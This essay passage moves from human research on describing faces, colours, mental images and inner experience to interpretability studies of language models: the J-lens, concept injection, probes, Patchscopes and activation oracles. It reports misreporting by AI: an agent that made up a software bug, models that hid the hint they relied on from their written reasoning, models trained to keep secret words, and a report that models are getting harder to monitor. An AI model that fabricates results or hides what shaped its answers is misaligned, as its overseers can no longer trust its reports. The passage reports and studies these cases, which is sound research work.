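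A lower success rate need not mean a worse memory, because describing a face might make people more reluctant to choose anyone. The replication could not separate these two explanations because its line-ups always contained the robber. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes added line-ups without him in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. Among 717 students given a description or control task immediately, the describers did no worse than the others, with 52 per cent finding the robber against 49 per cent. When the task followed a 20-minute delay, describers were worse at telling the robber from innocent people. Late descriptions also contained fewer distinguishing features relative to generic ones. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* extended the finding of fewer correct identifications to older adults and different materials.

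Describing something doesn't seem to erase the visual memory of it. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, cite an experiment in the 1990 paper in which limiting the time for recognition reduced the harm. This makes sense if the accurate visual memory survives and people reach it before the verbal one. Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, adds that describing one thing can interfere with memory for another. The harm may therefore come from a way of thinking that describing brings on, rather than from the content of the description.

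In other conditions, describing a face helps people recognize it later. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people see a series of faces and describe each one just after it disappears. They later recognize these faces better than faces after which they counted backwards. So asking a witness for a description partly measures the memory and partly changes it, and may strengthen or weaken it depending on when the witness is asked.

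### Shades that no one can name

Some of the differences people see between colours may be too fine for concepts, and so for words. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke developed the idea that perception has *non-conceptual content*, meaning that a person can see the world as being a certain way without having the concepts needed to specify it. A sentence expresses concepts, so it would leave this content out.

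Diana Raffman argues that some experiences can't be put into words because people can't remember them precisely enough. Metzinger and Walde, in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, illustrate her argument with two neighbouring shades, turquoise 34 and turquoise 35. People can distinguish them side by side, but if they see only one after a short break, they can't say which it is. Metzinger and Walde conclude that people can attend to thousands of exact shades but cannot form lasting concepts of them, except for pure red, yellow, green and blue. This is a stronger argument than a shortage of names, because people could invent a name for turquoise 34 but still couldn't tell when to use it.

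In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell replied that people don't need a name for every shade. Someone looking at a sample can think "that shade", and this thought is exactly as fine-grained as the experience. McDowell added that the ability to think of the shade must outlast the sample, if only briefly, to count as a concept.

A woman in a paint shop looks at two cards, turquoise 34 and turquoise 35, and thinks of the first, "I want that shade." While she can see both cards, her thought picks out 34 and excludes 35. The assistant takes them away and brings one back a minute later, and she can't tell whether it is the one she wanted. McDowell requires a concept to outlast the experience, so by his standard she no longer has the concept, if she ever had it. Sean Kelly pressed an objection of this kind in 2001. A defender could drop the requirement and say that the concept lasts only while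 the card is in view. But as Heck pointed out in 2000, she can single out "that shade" only because she already sees it, so the concept can hardly explain why her experience is so specific.

Even if McDowell is right about her thought, he has not shown that she can express the shade in a sentence that can be understood on its own. Over the telephone, the assistant can't tell from "that shade" which turquoise she means. In the shop, the assistant can look at the card. She could also read out the number printed on it, but then the assistant would need the paint company's chart to identify the shade.

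Zoltan Jakab argues that blue is hard to convey in words because the experience has no parts. "Imagine a blue triangle" works for a listener who knows blue and knows triangles, because the instruction says how to combine them. A listener who doesn't know blue has no simpler experiences to build it from. Metzinger and Walde, responding to Jakab, object that parts would not solve the problem, because a description would convey how the parts were arranged but not what each part was like.

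### Whether mental images are pictures or descriptions

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether mental images are at all like photographs, which must lose something when put into words. Stephen Kosslyn holds that mental images are *depictive*, meaning that parts of the image stand for parts of the object, and distances in the image correspond to distances in the scene. Zenon Pylyshyn held that they are structured descriptions in an inner code, more like sentences, however pictorial they may seem.

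Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser had people memorize the map of a fictional island with landmarks such as a hut, a well and a lake. The participants pictured the map, focused on one landmark and pressed a button when they "arrived" at another. Participants took longer when the landmarks were farther apart, as if they were scanning a picture. Pylyshyn answered that people know longer journeys take more time and reproduce that timing when asked to imagine one. When he asked people to judge only the compass direction from one landmark to another, distance no longer affected their times.

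Kosslyn later looked for evidence in the brain. Imagining an object can activate early visual areas, which are laid out roughly like a map of the visual field. In a 1999 experiment, magnetic stimulation of these areas slowed people's judgements about imagined patterns. Pylyshyn replied that activity in a map-like area does not show that the brain uses its layout as a picture. The evidence favours some picture-like component in ordinary imagery, but it doesn't show that all imagery works this way.

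Neither view settles how much of a mental image is lost when someone describes it. If Kosslyn is right, the person has to convert a picture-like format into words, and everyday language will leave out most of the shapes and positions. But someone could still write out a picture of limited precision as a list of numbers, as with the colour in the last section. If Pylyshyn is right, the image is already something like a text, which could in principle be translated into English without loss. But it might contain inner symbols that English has no words for, and the person might not have access to most of them.

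Pictorial and descriptive views of mental imagery differ over what a report of an image can leave out. Dennett used the example of an imagined tiger. Most people who picture one can't say how many stripes it has. On a strongly pictorial view, the stripes may be there but hard to count. If the image is more like a description, it can represent the tiger as striped without specifying a number, so a speaker who gives no number has omitted nothing.

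In a 1985 experiment by Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg that seemed to support the descriptive view, people memorized a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, having noticed only one of the animals. None could find the other animal in their mental image, but they found it after drawing the figure from memory. In 1993 Maria Brandimonte and Walter Gerbino had people repeat a meaningless syllable while they studied the figure, which made it harder to name. More people could then find the second animal in their mental image. Calling the figure a duck may therefore have made other information in the image harder to use, much as describing a robber can interfere with recognizing his face.

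### People without images and thoughts without words

Some people say they have no mental images. Adam Zeman and colleagues named this condition *aphantasia* in 2015. In a later survey, about 4 per cent of people reported absent or very weak imagery, including under 1 per cent who reported none. Many people with aphantasia had assumed that phrases like "picture a beach" were figures of speech. They had used the ordinary words for imagery for years, and neither they nor their friends had noticed that the words meant something different to them.

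Physical measures give some support to people with aphantasia, who report little or no visual imagery. When researchers show red to one eye and green to the other, people tend to see one colour at a time, and most are more likely to see the colour they have just imagined. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found almost no such effect in people with aphantasia. In another study, most people's pupils narrowed when they imagined something bright, but the researchers found no evidence of this in people with aphantasia.

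People with aphantasia may still keep much visual information. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) asked people to draw rooms from memory. Participants with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used more written labels, but they placed objects about as accurately as other people and drew fewer that hadn't been in the room. In 2025 a team including Pearson could tell from activity in the early visual cortex which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. If people with aphantasia are right that they experience no image, the brain can hold visual information without that experience. The sparse account of Sperling's experiment assumes something similar about the unreported letters.

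People answering questionnaires have to generalize about their inner lives, which they may do badly. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt instead has people carry a beeper that sounds at random times. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer questions them about it within a day. In a study with Christopher Heavey (2008), 30 students gave ten samples each. Inner seeing occurred in 34 per cent of the samples, inner speech in 26 per cent and feelings in 26 per cent. In 22 per cent, the students reported *unsymbolized thinking*, a definite thought with no words or images, such as wondering whether a friend will be driving.

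Individuals varied widely around these averages. Some had inner speech in most of their samples and others had none, and Hurlburt has met many people who were sure they thought in words until they saw their own samples. Pictures may not be the only experiences that are hard to describe accurately. If the students were right about their unsymbolized thoughts, a thought can be easy to put into a sentence even though it didn't come as one. The sentence may then get the subject right but add a form that the thought didn't have.

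Feelings are also hard to describe because people differ in how well they can identify them. Peter Sifneos introduced the term *alexithymia* in the 1970s for a marked difficulty in recognizing and naming one's own emotions. Naming an emotion can also change the response to it. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues (2007) scanned people's brains while they looked at angry and frightened faces. The amygdala, a region involved in emotional responses, was less active when participants chose a word for the emotion than when they chose a name that fitted the person's gender. This is another reason to suspect that putting a state into words changes it, although lower brain activity doesn't show that people felt differently.

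The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who examined Hurlburt's method in a book they wrote together in 2007, doubts that even careful interviews capture experience reliably. People may fill gaps with their theories about the mind, and an interviewer's questions may suggest answers. Hurlburt tries to limit these problems by asking only about the moment before the beep and by training people over several days. When the two men disagreed about what a participant had experienced, they had no independent record of that moment.

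## What language models can say about their own internal states

Researchers can save every activation a language model computes while it answers a question, change one of them and run the same computation again. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel could not return to the moment of the beep in this way to find out who was right. Rerunning the model lets researchers test whether a real system has anything like Bengio's compact state, a small part of the internal state that is put into words while the rest is left out.

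In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models do have such a part, which they call the *J-space*. It developed during training, unlike the bottleneck Bengio proposed, which would be built into an agent. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the team repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

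### How the J-lens works

The team's method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how a very small change to one number in an activation halfway through the model affects the last layer's activations. The change passes through the remaining layers and has a slight effect both at that token and at later ones. Doubling such a small change doubles its effect, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix can describe the whole relationship. Each entry gives the change in one number of the last layer per unit of change in one number of the middle layer.

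A single table describes a single passage, in which a concept may be serving some unusual purpose. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the tables over many positions in a thousand passages, which gives one matrix J for each layer that they can reuse on any text. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own output step, which normally turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

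lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix from the output step, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout, which lists the words that an activation like this one tends to make more likely, immediately or later in the text.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why the later words matter. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although the next word will probably be something else. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output step directly to the middle activation. Its results match those of the J-lens in the last few layers, but in earlier layers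 they are mostly meaningless fragments.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 correctly continues with "8". The J-lens readout from the middle layers contains "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### How large the J-space is

Each token has a J-lens vector, and pushing an activation in that vector's direction makes the token more likely. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so combining enough of these vectors could produce any activation. To narrow the range, Gurnee and colleagues combine only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the combination of this kind that matches it most closely, and the remainder is outside the J-space.

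In Sonnet 4.5, meaningful readouts begin a little over a third of the way through the layers and continue until shortly before the end, where they become predictions of the next token. In between, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once. They explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random vectors would.

Twenty-five active tokens may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the readouts at any one comma showed only about six of the words it had read so far, and a single layer showed only one or two. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readouts once it had read the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. The readouts evidently reflected the category rather than a memory of each item.

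This is the kind of small selection that Bengio had in mind. But variance is a poor measure of importance. It measures how much the numbers vary, not how many bits they carry or how much the model's behaviour depends on them. Testing that dependence requires changing the J-space and seeing how the behaviour changes.

### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they reran the prompt and replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

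This had to work to some extent, because the J-lens selects vectors by their effect on the output. The team therefore also built concept vectors without the lens, by recording the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical vector lay in the J-space. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength. When the team swapped the remainder while holding the J-space fixed, so that the concept could not re-enter it, the rate fell to zero.

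The same swaps also redirect reasoning. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector in the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as expected if the model first works out the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the "spider" vector simply contained a bit of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

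The model can also use one word to answer several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Such swaps were less reliable, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials across 16 types of question, or 101 at double strength. They failed mainly when the original word was weak in the readout, and swaps of number words did especially badly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may find the wrong vectors for them.

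### What the model can do without the J-space

If the J-space resembles a workspace, routine processing should not need it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout in all of these tasks, so finding a word there does not show that the model is using it.

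A model can also use information that does not appear in the readout. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has used. It did this well even though the readout contained no numbers. When the team asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. Much as with the model's count, the woman in the kitchen could report the rain only after a question had brought it into her compact state.

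The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. When the team removed the vectors over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, and the model's summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. The removal hurt performance on arithmetic word problems much less if the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

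An experiment on Haiku 4.5 shows that training a model in what it would say can change what it does when nobody asks. This bears on Bengio's suggestion that practice in putting states into words would reshape the states. The team trained the model only on what to write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, using reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They then had it summarize, without interruption, the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and made one up. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it again, to 0.22.

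### Access, experience and the name "workspace"

The paper's claims about consciousness concern what philosophers call *access consciousness*. A state is conscious in this sense if the system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space supports these functions, but take no position on whether a model has any experiences. In its plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic states that the experiments do not show that Claude can feel anything, and doubts that any experiment could settle the matter. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) notes that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, which could easily lead readers to think it claims more than it does.

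One experiment shows why a model's own testimony can't settle whether it has experiences. When researchers removed the strongest J-space contents while Claude described its experience, its language became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the J-space seems to supply the vocabulary of experience for whomever Claude is describing.

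The neuroscientist Erik Hoel criticizes the whole approach in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He argues that the J-lens measures reportability, so it is no surprise that the states it picks out are reportable, and that flexible reasoning comes naturally with reportability. He adds that the team drew the boundary between the "workspace" layers and the final output layers after looking at the data, which the team acknowledges in the paper. He also cites someone else's early analysis, in which various open models lacked the sharp division into three groups of layers that the paper shows for Sonnet 4.5.

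The circularity objection is strong against the simplest report experiments, but weaker against the rest. The definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that swapping "spider" will change the number of legs the model gives, or that the model will keep writing in the same language when a swap changes which language it names. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness make a similar point in the external commentary, where they call the central finding far from trivial. They accept that the models have a privileged set of representations, but are not yet convinced that these form a single stream with shared mechanisms, as a workspace would require, because vectors chosen for their influence on later words might have little else in common.

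Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern neuroscientific version of workspace theory, raised a different concern, that an early draft had not shown *ignition* in the J-space. Ignition is their term for the way a stimulus enters the brain's workspace abruptly and more or less completely. Anthropic responded with a new experiment that fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation shifted gradually with the blend, but from about the layer where meaningful readouts begin, it jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the result but still regard the lack of brain-like feedback loops as a key difference. Hoel thinks such jumps show only that a model commits to an interpretation when the input is ambiguous.

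Nanda's team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, so they are not unique to Claude. But on some of their prompts, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer worked about equally well, which weakens the evidence about the order of the steps. The replication also doesn't resolve Hoel's point about groups of layers, because a model could store intermediate results as words without having three neat groups. Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce false positives.

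The J-lens misses whatever has no one-token name. It also returns a list of words without the relations between them, so if a readout contains "dog", "man" and "bite", one can't tell who bit whom. Bengio wanted each value in the compact state to carry a key for this reason, but a J-lens readout has no keys. Anthropic describes Claude's workspace as made almost entirely of words, but a search that begins with words would find little else. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they may have found only part of the workspace, and predict that models able to produce images could also develop a visual part.

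### Asking a model about an injected concept

In the experiments so far, researchers read or changed the J-space while the model did an ordinary task. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, who later supervised the J-space work, asked models directly about their internal states. He made a vector for a concept by subtracting average activations from the activations the concept produced. He then told the model that researchers might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one, adding the vector to the model's activations while it read the question. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing a thought and named the right concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It almost never reported one when Lindsey had injected nothing.

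It matters that the model had to say yes before naming the concept, because adding a "lightning" vector makes the word "lightning" more likely in any case. The name alone would therefore be weak evidence of introspection. For the model to say yes first, the injection must also affect its answer to a question that has nothing to do with lightning.

Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test by writing the opening of the model's reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. When they injected a single J-lens vector into the user's message, the model named the right concept in most trials. This task is easier than Lindsey's, so the higher rate doesn't show that introspection has improved. Two other results show that the answer comes from the J-space. Injecting the part of a concept vector outside the J-space produced few correct reports, even at several times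 the strength. Correct reports also fell from 54 per cent to 9 per cent when the team switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads (components that copy information from one token position to another) that best relay J-space contents. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce correct reports.

When the team injected nothing but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". As a report of an injection, this is a confabulation. But "elephant" had also appeared in the J-lens readout while the model was reading the question, so the answer may have reflected something in the model's internal state, even though the model was wrong about how it got there.

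Dehaene and Naccache note that people make this kind of mistake too, and compare it with earlier Anthropic work in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. Hoel doubts that the injection results show introspection, and argues that less human-like explanations fit better once researchers add proper controls. Even if they do show introspection, a success rate of one in five, in the best conditions, is too low to rely on a model's answer about a particular state.

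### When a probe does better than the model's answer

A model may also fail to report something that researchers can easily find in its activations. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) gave each request three labels for what it requires of an AI assistant: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world. For example, "book me a flight" changes something, while "find me a flight" doesn't.

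They trained a probe for each label on 1,600 requests, using activations from the last token before the model began to answer. They then tested the probes on 920 other requests and asked the same models to give the labels in words, after explaining the scheme and showing four examples. The table gives the percentage of requests with all three labels correct.

| Model | Probes | Asked in words |
|---|---|---|
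| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 54.4 |

For 29.6 per cent of the requests, the probes got everything right but Llama's verbal answer did not. Only 3.6 per cent had a fully correct verbal answer and an error from the probes. Choo and colleagues call the information the probes read "structured but silent".

The gap between the probes and Llama's verbal answers shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, and that this particular prompt did not get it out of the model. It doesn't show that the model had worked out the labels but couldn't report them, because the probes learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, while the model was given four. Classifiers trained on the same 1,600 examples, but using only the text of the request, got 83 to 86 per cent right. They too beat Llama's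 verbal answers, by at least 15 points, without access to its activations, so much of the gap may come from the extra training.

The activations did contain information that these text classifiers could not use. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama's activations got 60.5 per cent completely right, against 38.6 per cent for the best text classifier. But a careful reader could work out the labels from the request, so this information is not privileged.

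The results also don't show that the model uses what the probes found, since a probe can pick up information that later layers don't use. Choo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing the activations to see whether the model then chooses different tools. In the experiments on line length, a test of this kind showed that a model relied on a number missing from the readout, and the model could report that number when asked. So when a model doesn't report a piece of information in one setting, it may not be using it, may be using it without reporting it, or may be able to report it in response to a better question.

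Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out things that influenced the answer, although people often read it as a report of how the model reached its conclusion. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, describes tests in which models relied on a hint hidden in a multiple-choice question but often didn't mention it in their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

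## Translating activations with a second language model

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, and a J-lens readout lists words without the relations between them. A language model can write sentences on any subject, so several teams have given one an activation in place of a word and had it describe the activation. This model is called the *verbalizer*, and it usually starts as a copy of the target model, which produced the activation.

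The simplest method, the logit lens, uses no verbalizer. This forerunner of the J-lens applies the target model's output step directly to an activation from a middle layer. A later version, the tuned lens, first makes a linear adjustment to the activation. Researchers fit this adjustment separately for each layer to match the model's final activations. Both methods produce only a ranked list of candidates for the next token.

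### Putting an activation into another prompt

In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues moved an activation from one text into another and let the model finish its computation there. In one example, they gave Vicuna 13B the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saved the activation at the last token. They then ran the same model on a second prompt, which listed three other names, each followed by a short description, and ended with "x". At a chosen layer, they replaced the activation at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue. The model followed the pattern of the prompt and described whatever the saved activation represented. The method requires no extra training and no correct answers.

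| Layer of the saved activation | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or by queens consort |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, with the years of her life, her marriage and her humanitarian work |

In the first layers the activation seems to represent only Wales. The model then incorporates the earlier words of the name, and by the sixth layer it has identified the person. The logit lens shows nothing this clear in these early layers.

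The last row also contains the years 1961 to 1997, and we can't tell whether those were in the activation. After the overwriting, the later layers still use what the model learned about Diana in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this computation can add information, although nothing more from the original prompt can enter. The description could therefore be true of Diana but include details that were never in the activation.

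Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a similar method with a partial remedy. They put the activation into a message to Llama 2 70B and began the model's reply with a promise to summarize that message. They then compared each token's probability with and without the activation, given the words already written. If the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" and "attraction" is equally likely in both cases, the word probably just continues the sentence. However, a small difference doesn't show that the activation lacks the information, because the preceding words may already have made the token predictable.

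Patchscopes did well against probes in an early comparison, but the scoring and training data favoured it. Given GPT-J's activation for a company, it named the chief executive 47.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.0 per cent for a probe, and it was significantly better on six of twelve such tasks. A Patchscopes answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 tokens after the activation was inserted at any one of the model's layers, while the probe was allowed only one answer. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training a probe.

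### Training the verbalizer

An ordinary language model has not been trained to take a vector from the middle of a network in place of a word. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, therefore trained the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a commercial language model writes the prompts for the target and the questions and answers about them. A prompt might tell the target to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer receives the target's activations from one layer at its own first layer, followed by a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and is trained to produce the written answer. In some examples the activations come only from the conversation that follows the instruction, so the verbalizer has to infer the persona from its effects.

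The training helps. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran both methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). The trained verbalizer named a country's currency correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for Patchscopes. But the correct answers in training describe the target's instructions, and nobody checks that the activations contain that information, so the verbalizer learns to guess if it is missing.

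Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training in the hope of getting a verbalizer that could answer any question about any activation. An activation oracle receives a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each activation v to the activation h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

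The bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h, so vectors from different sources end up the same length. Any information in v's original length is lost.

The training set has about a million examples of three types. Some are the LatentQA questions about instructions. Others are yes-or-no questions made from existing labelled datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In about 600,000, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives, so the answers come from the text itself. Training an oracle for the model Qwen3 8B took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

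Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that they or others had *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further on a narrow set of new data, to withhold information. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of trials, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat every other method, including simply questioning the model, on three of four tests. For each of these secrets, the team wrote two questions and kept the one that worked better on separate validation data. They warn that the oracles often guess wrongly, because nothing in the training teaches them to express doubt.

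### What the text alone can answer

If a question can be answered from the text that the target read, a correct answer reveals little about the target's internal state. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether verbalizers need the activations. They used six standard tasks, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport from the activations produced by a sentence that mentions the country or athlete. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the sentence and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the six tasks.

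| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Because Llama's weights encode the fact that Japan uses the yen, a verbalizer that recovers only the word "Japan" from the activations can still name the currency. A good score therefore shows that the country can be recovered from the activations, but not that the target model had retrieved its currency.

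To test whether verbalizers could succeed this way, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from activations. They then gave an ordinary Llama the question and the reconstructed text, including any errors. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token at one layer, Llama again averaged 0.64. When it used a single activation, the reconstructions were worse, and Llama averaged about 0.31 with the better of two reconstruction models. Patchscopes scored only about 0.10 when it was also limited to one activation from that layer and had one place to insert it, so much of its 0.38 came from having many attempts.

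These results show only that the standard tasks can't distinguish reconstructing the text from reading anything deeper. They don't prove that verbalizers reconstruct the text, or that activations contain nothing beyond it. The target computes its activations from the text and its own weights, so a copy with the same weights can recompute them from the same text. To test whether a verbalizer can read what the weights contribute, researchers have to give the target some knowledge that the verbalizer lacks.

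### When the verbalizer and the target know different facts

Li and colleagues did this with PersonaQA, a set of biographies of invented people. They fine-tuned the target on facts such as each person's country and favourite food. They then gave the verbalizer the target's activations from prompts about these people, and it had to answer questions about each person.

In the original version, the facts fit the names. A model that had not been trained on the biographies named the right country 36 per cent of the time from the text alone, and the LatentQA verbalizer got 72 per cent. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target on the shuffled biographies, the verbalizer's score for countries fell to 3 per cent. Its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than those the target had learned. In a third version, even the foods and countries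 were invented, and neither LatentQA nor Patchscopes got any answers right.

The activations might not have contained the invented facts, so Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on those facts too. Its scores rose to about those of a linear probe. They then gave this verbalizer activations from an ordinary Llama that had never encountered the facts. A faithful translation of those activations should contain none of the facts. The table gives averages over six kinds of fact.

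| Target knows the facts | Verbalizer knows the facts | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizer had learned at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact, so guessing accounts for part of the scores in the last two rows. Even so, its scores depended on which facts it had learned itself and hardly at all on which facts the target had learned. It apparently used the activation to identify the person in the question, then answered using facts from its own training.

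This is strong evidence against treating these verbalizers' answers as reports on the target, but it doesn't rule out a better verbalizer. Karvonen and colleagues, who knew an earlier version of the criticism, tested their oracles on their own set of 100 invented people with shuffled facts. The oracles had never seen these facts, and the prompts gave only a name. On the open models, accuracy was about 5 per cent for an untrained copy and about 14 per cent for oracles with broader training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, although broader training made no clear difference for that model.

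A verbalizer can sometimes extract facts that were in neither its own training data nor the input. The low scores may also partly reflect how the target models stored the facts. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

### What a fair test would need

A fair benchmark would test for information that the target has and the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the target on new facts, using a target whose training data ends later than the verbalizer's, or collecting inputs to which the two models respond differently. If adding the target's activations then changes the verbalizer's answer to match the target's, the verbalizer is probably reading the activations. The benchmark also needs text-only controls and a run in which the verbalizer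 gets the question but no activations.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda applied several such controls, with discouraging results. They asked an oracle whether Qwen models were hiding information about politically sensitive events in China. The oracle did as well or better without the activations. It had started as a copy of Qwen, so it already contained information about the events, and its training had apparently made it more likely to discuss them.

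In another of their tests, the oracle received activations from short neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to". The team made these phrases identical and changed only the text before them. For instance, the target worked on a puzzle about a swimming pool with or without a measurement it needed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. It did not find the difference, though activations at such phrases may not contain it.

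In a more encouraging result, the team added a weak "pirate" vector to the target's activations while it chatted about its day. A language model given the resulting text reported nothing unusual, but the oracle's output mentioned "the mysteries of the sea", which it could not have got from the text. However, a vector that researchers add may be easier to detect than most of what a model computes by itself.

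Later work supplies some of what Li and colleagues asked for. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training questions by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The correct answer therefore comes from what the target went on to write, not from its instructions. This change alone raised the oracle's score on the team's new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Using activations from several layers and making other adjustments raised it to 0.435. The new oracles also improved considerably on an AObench test that uses identical words in different contexts.

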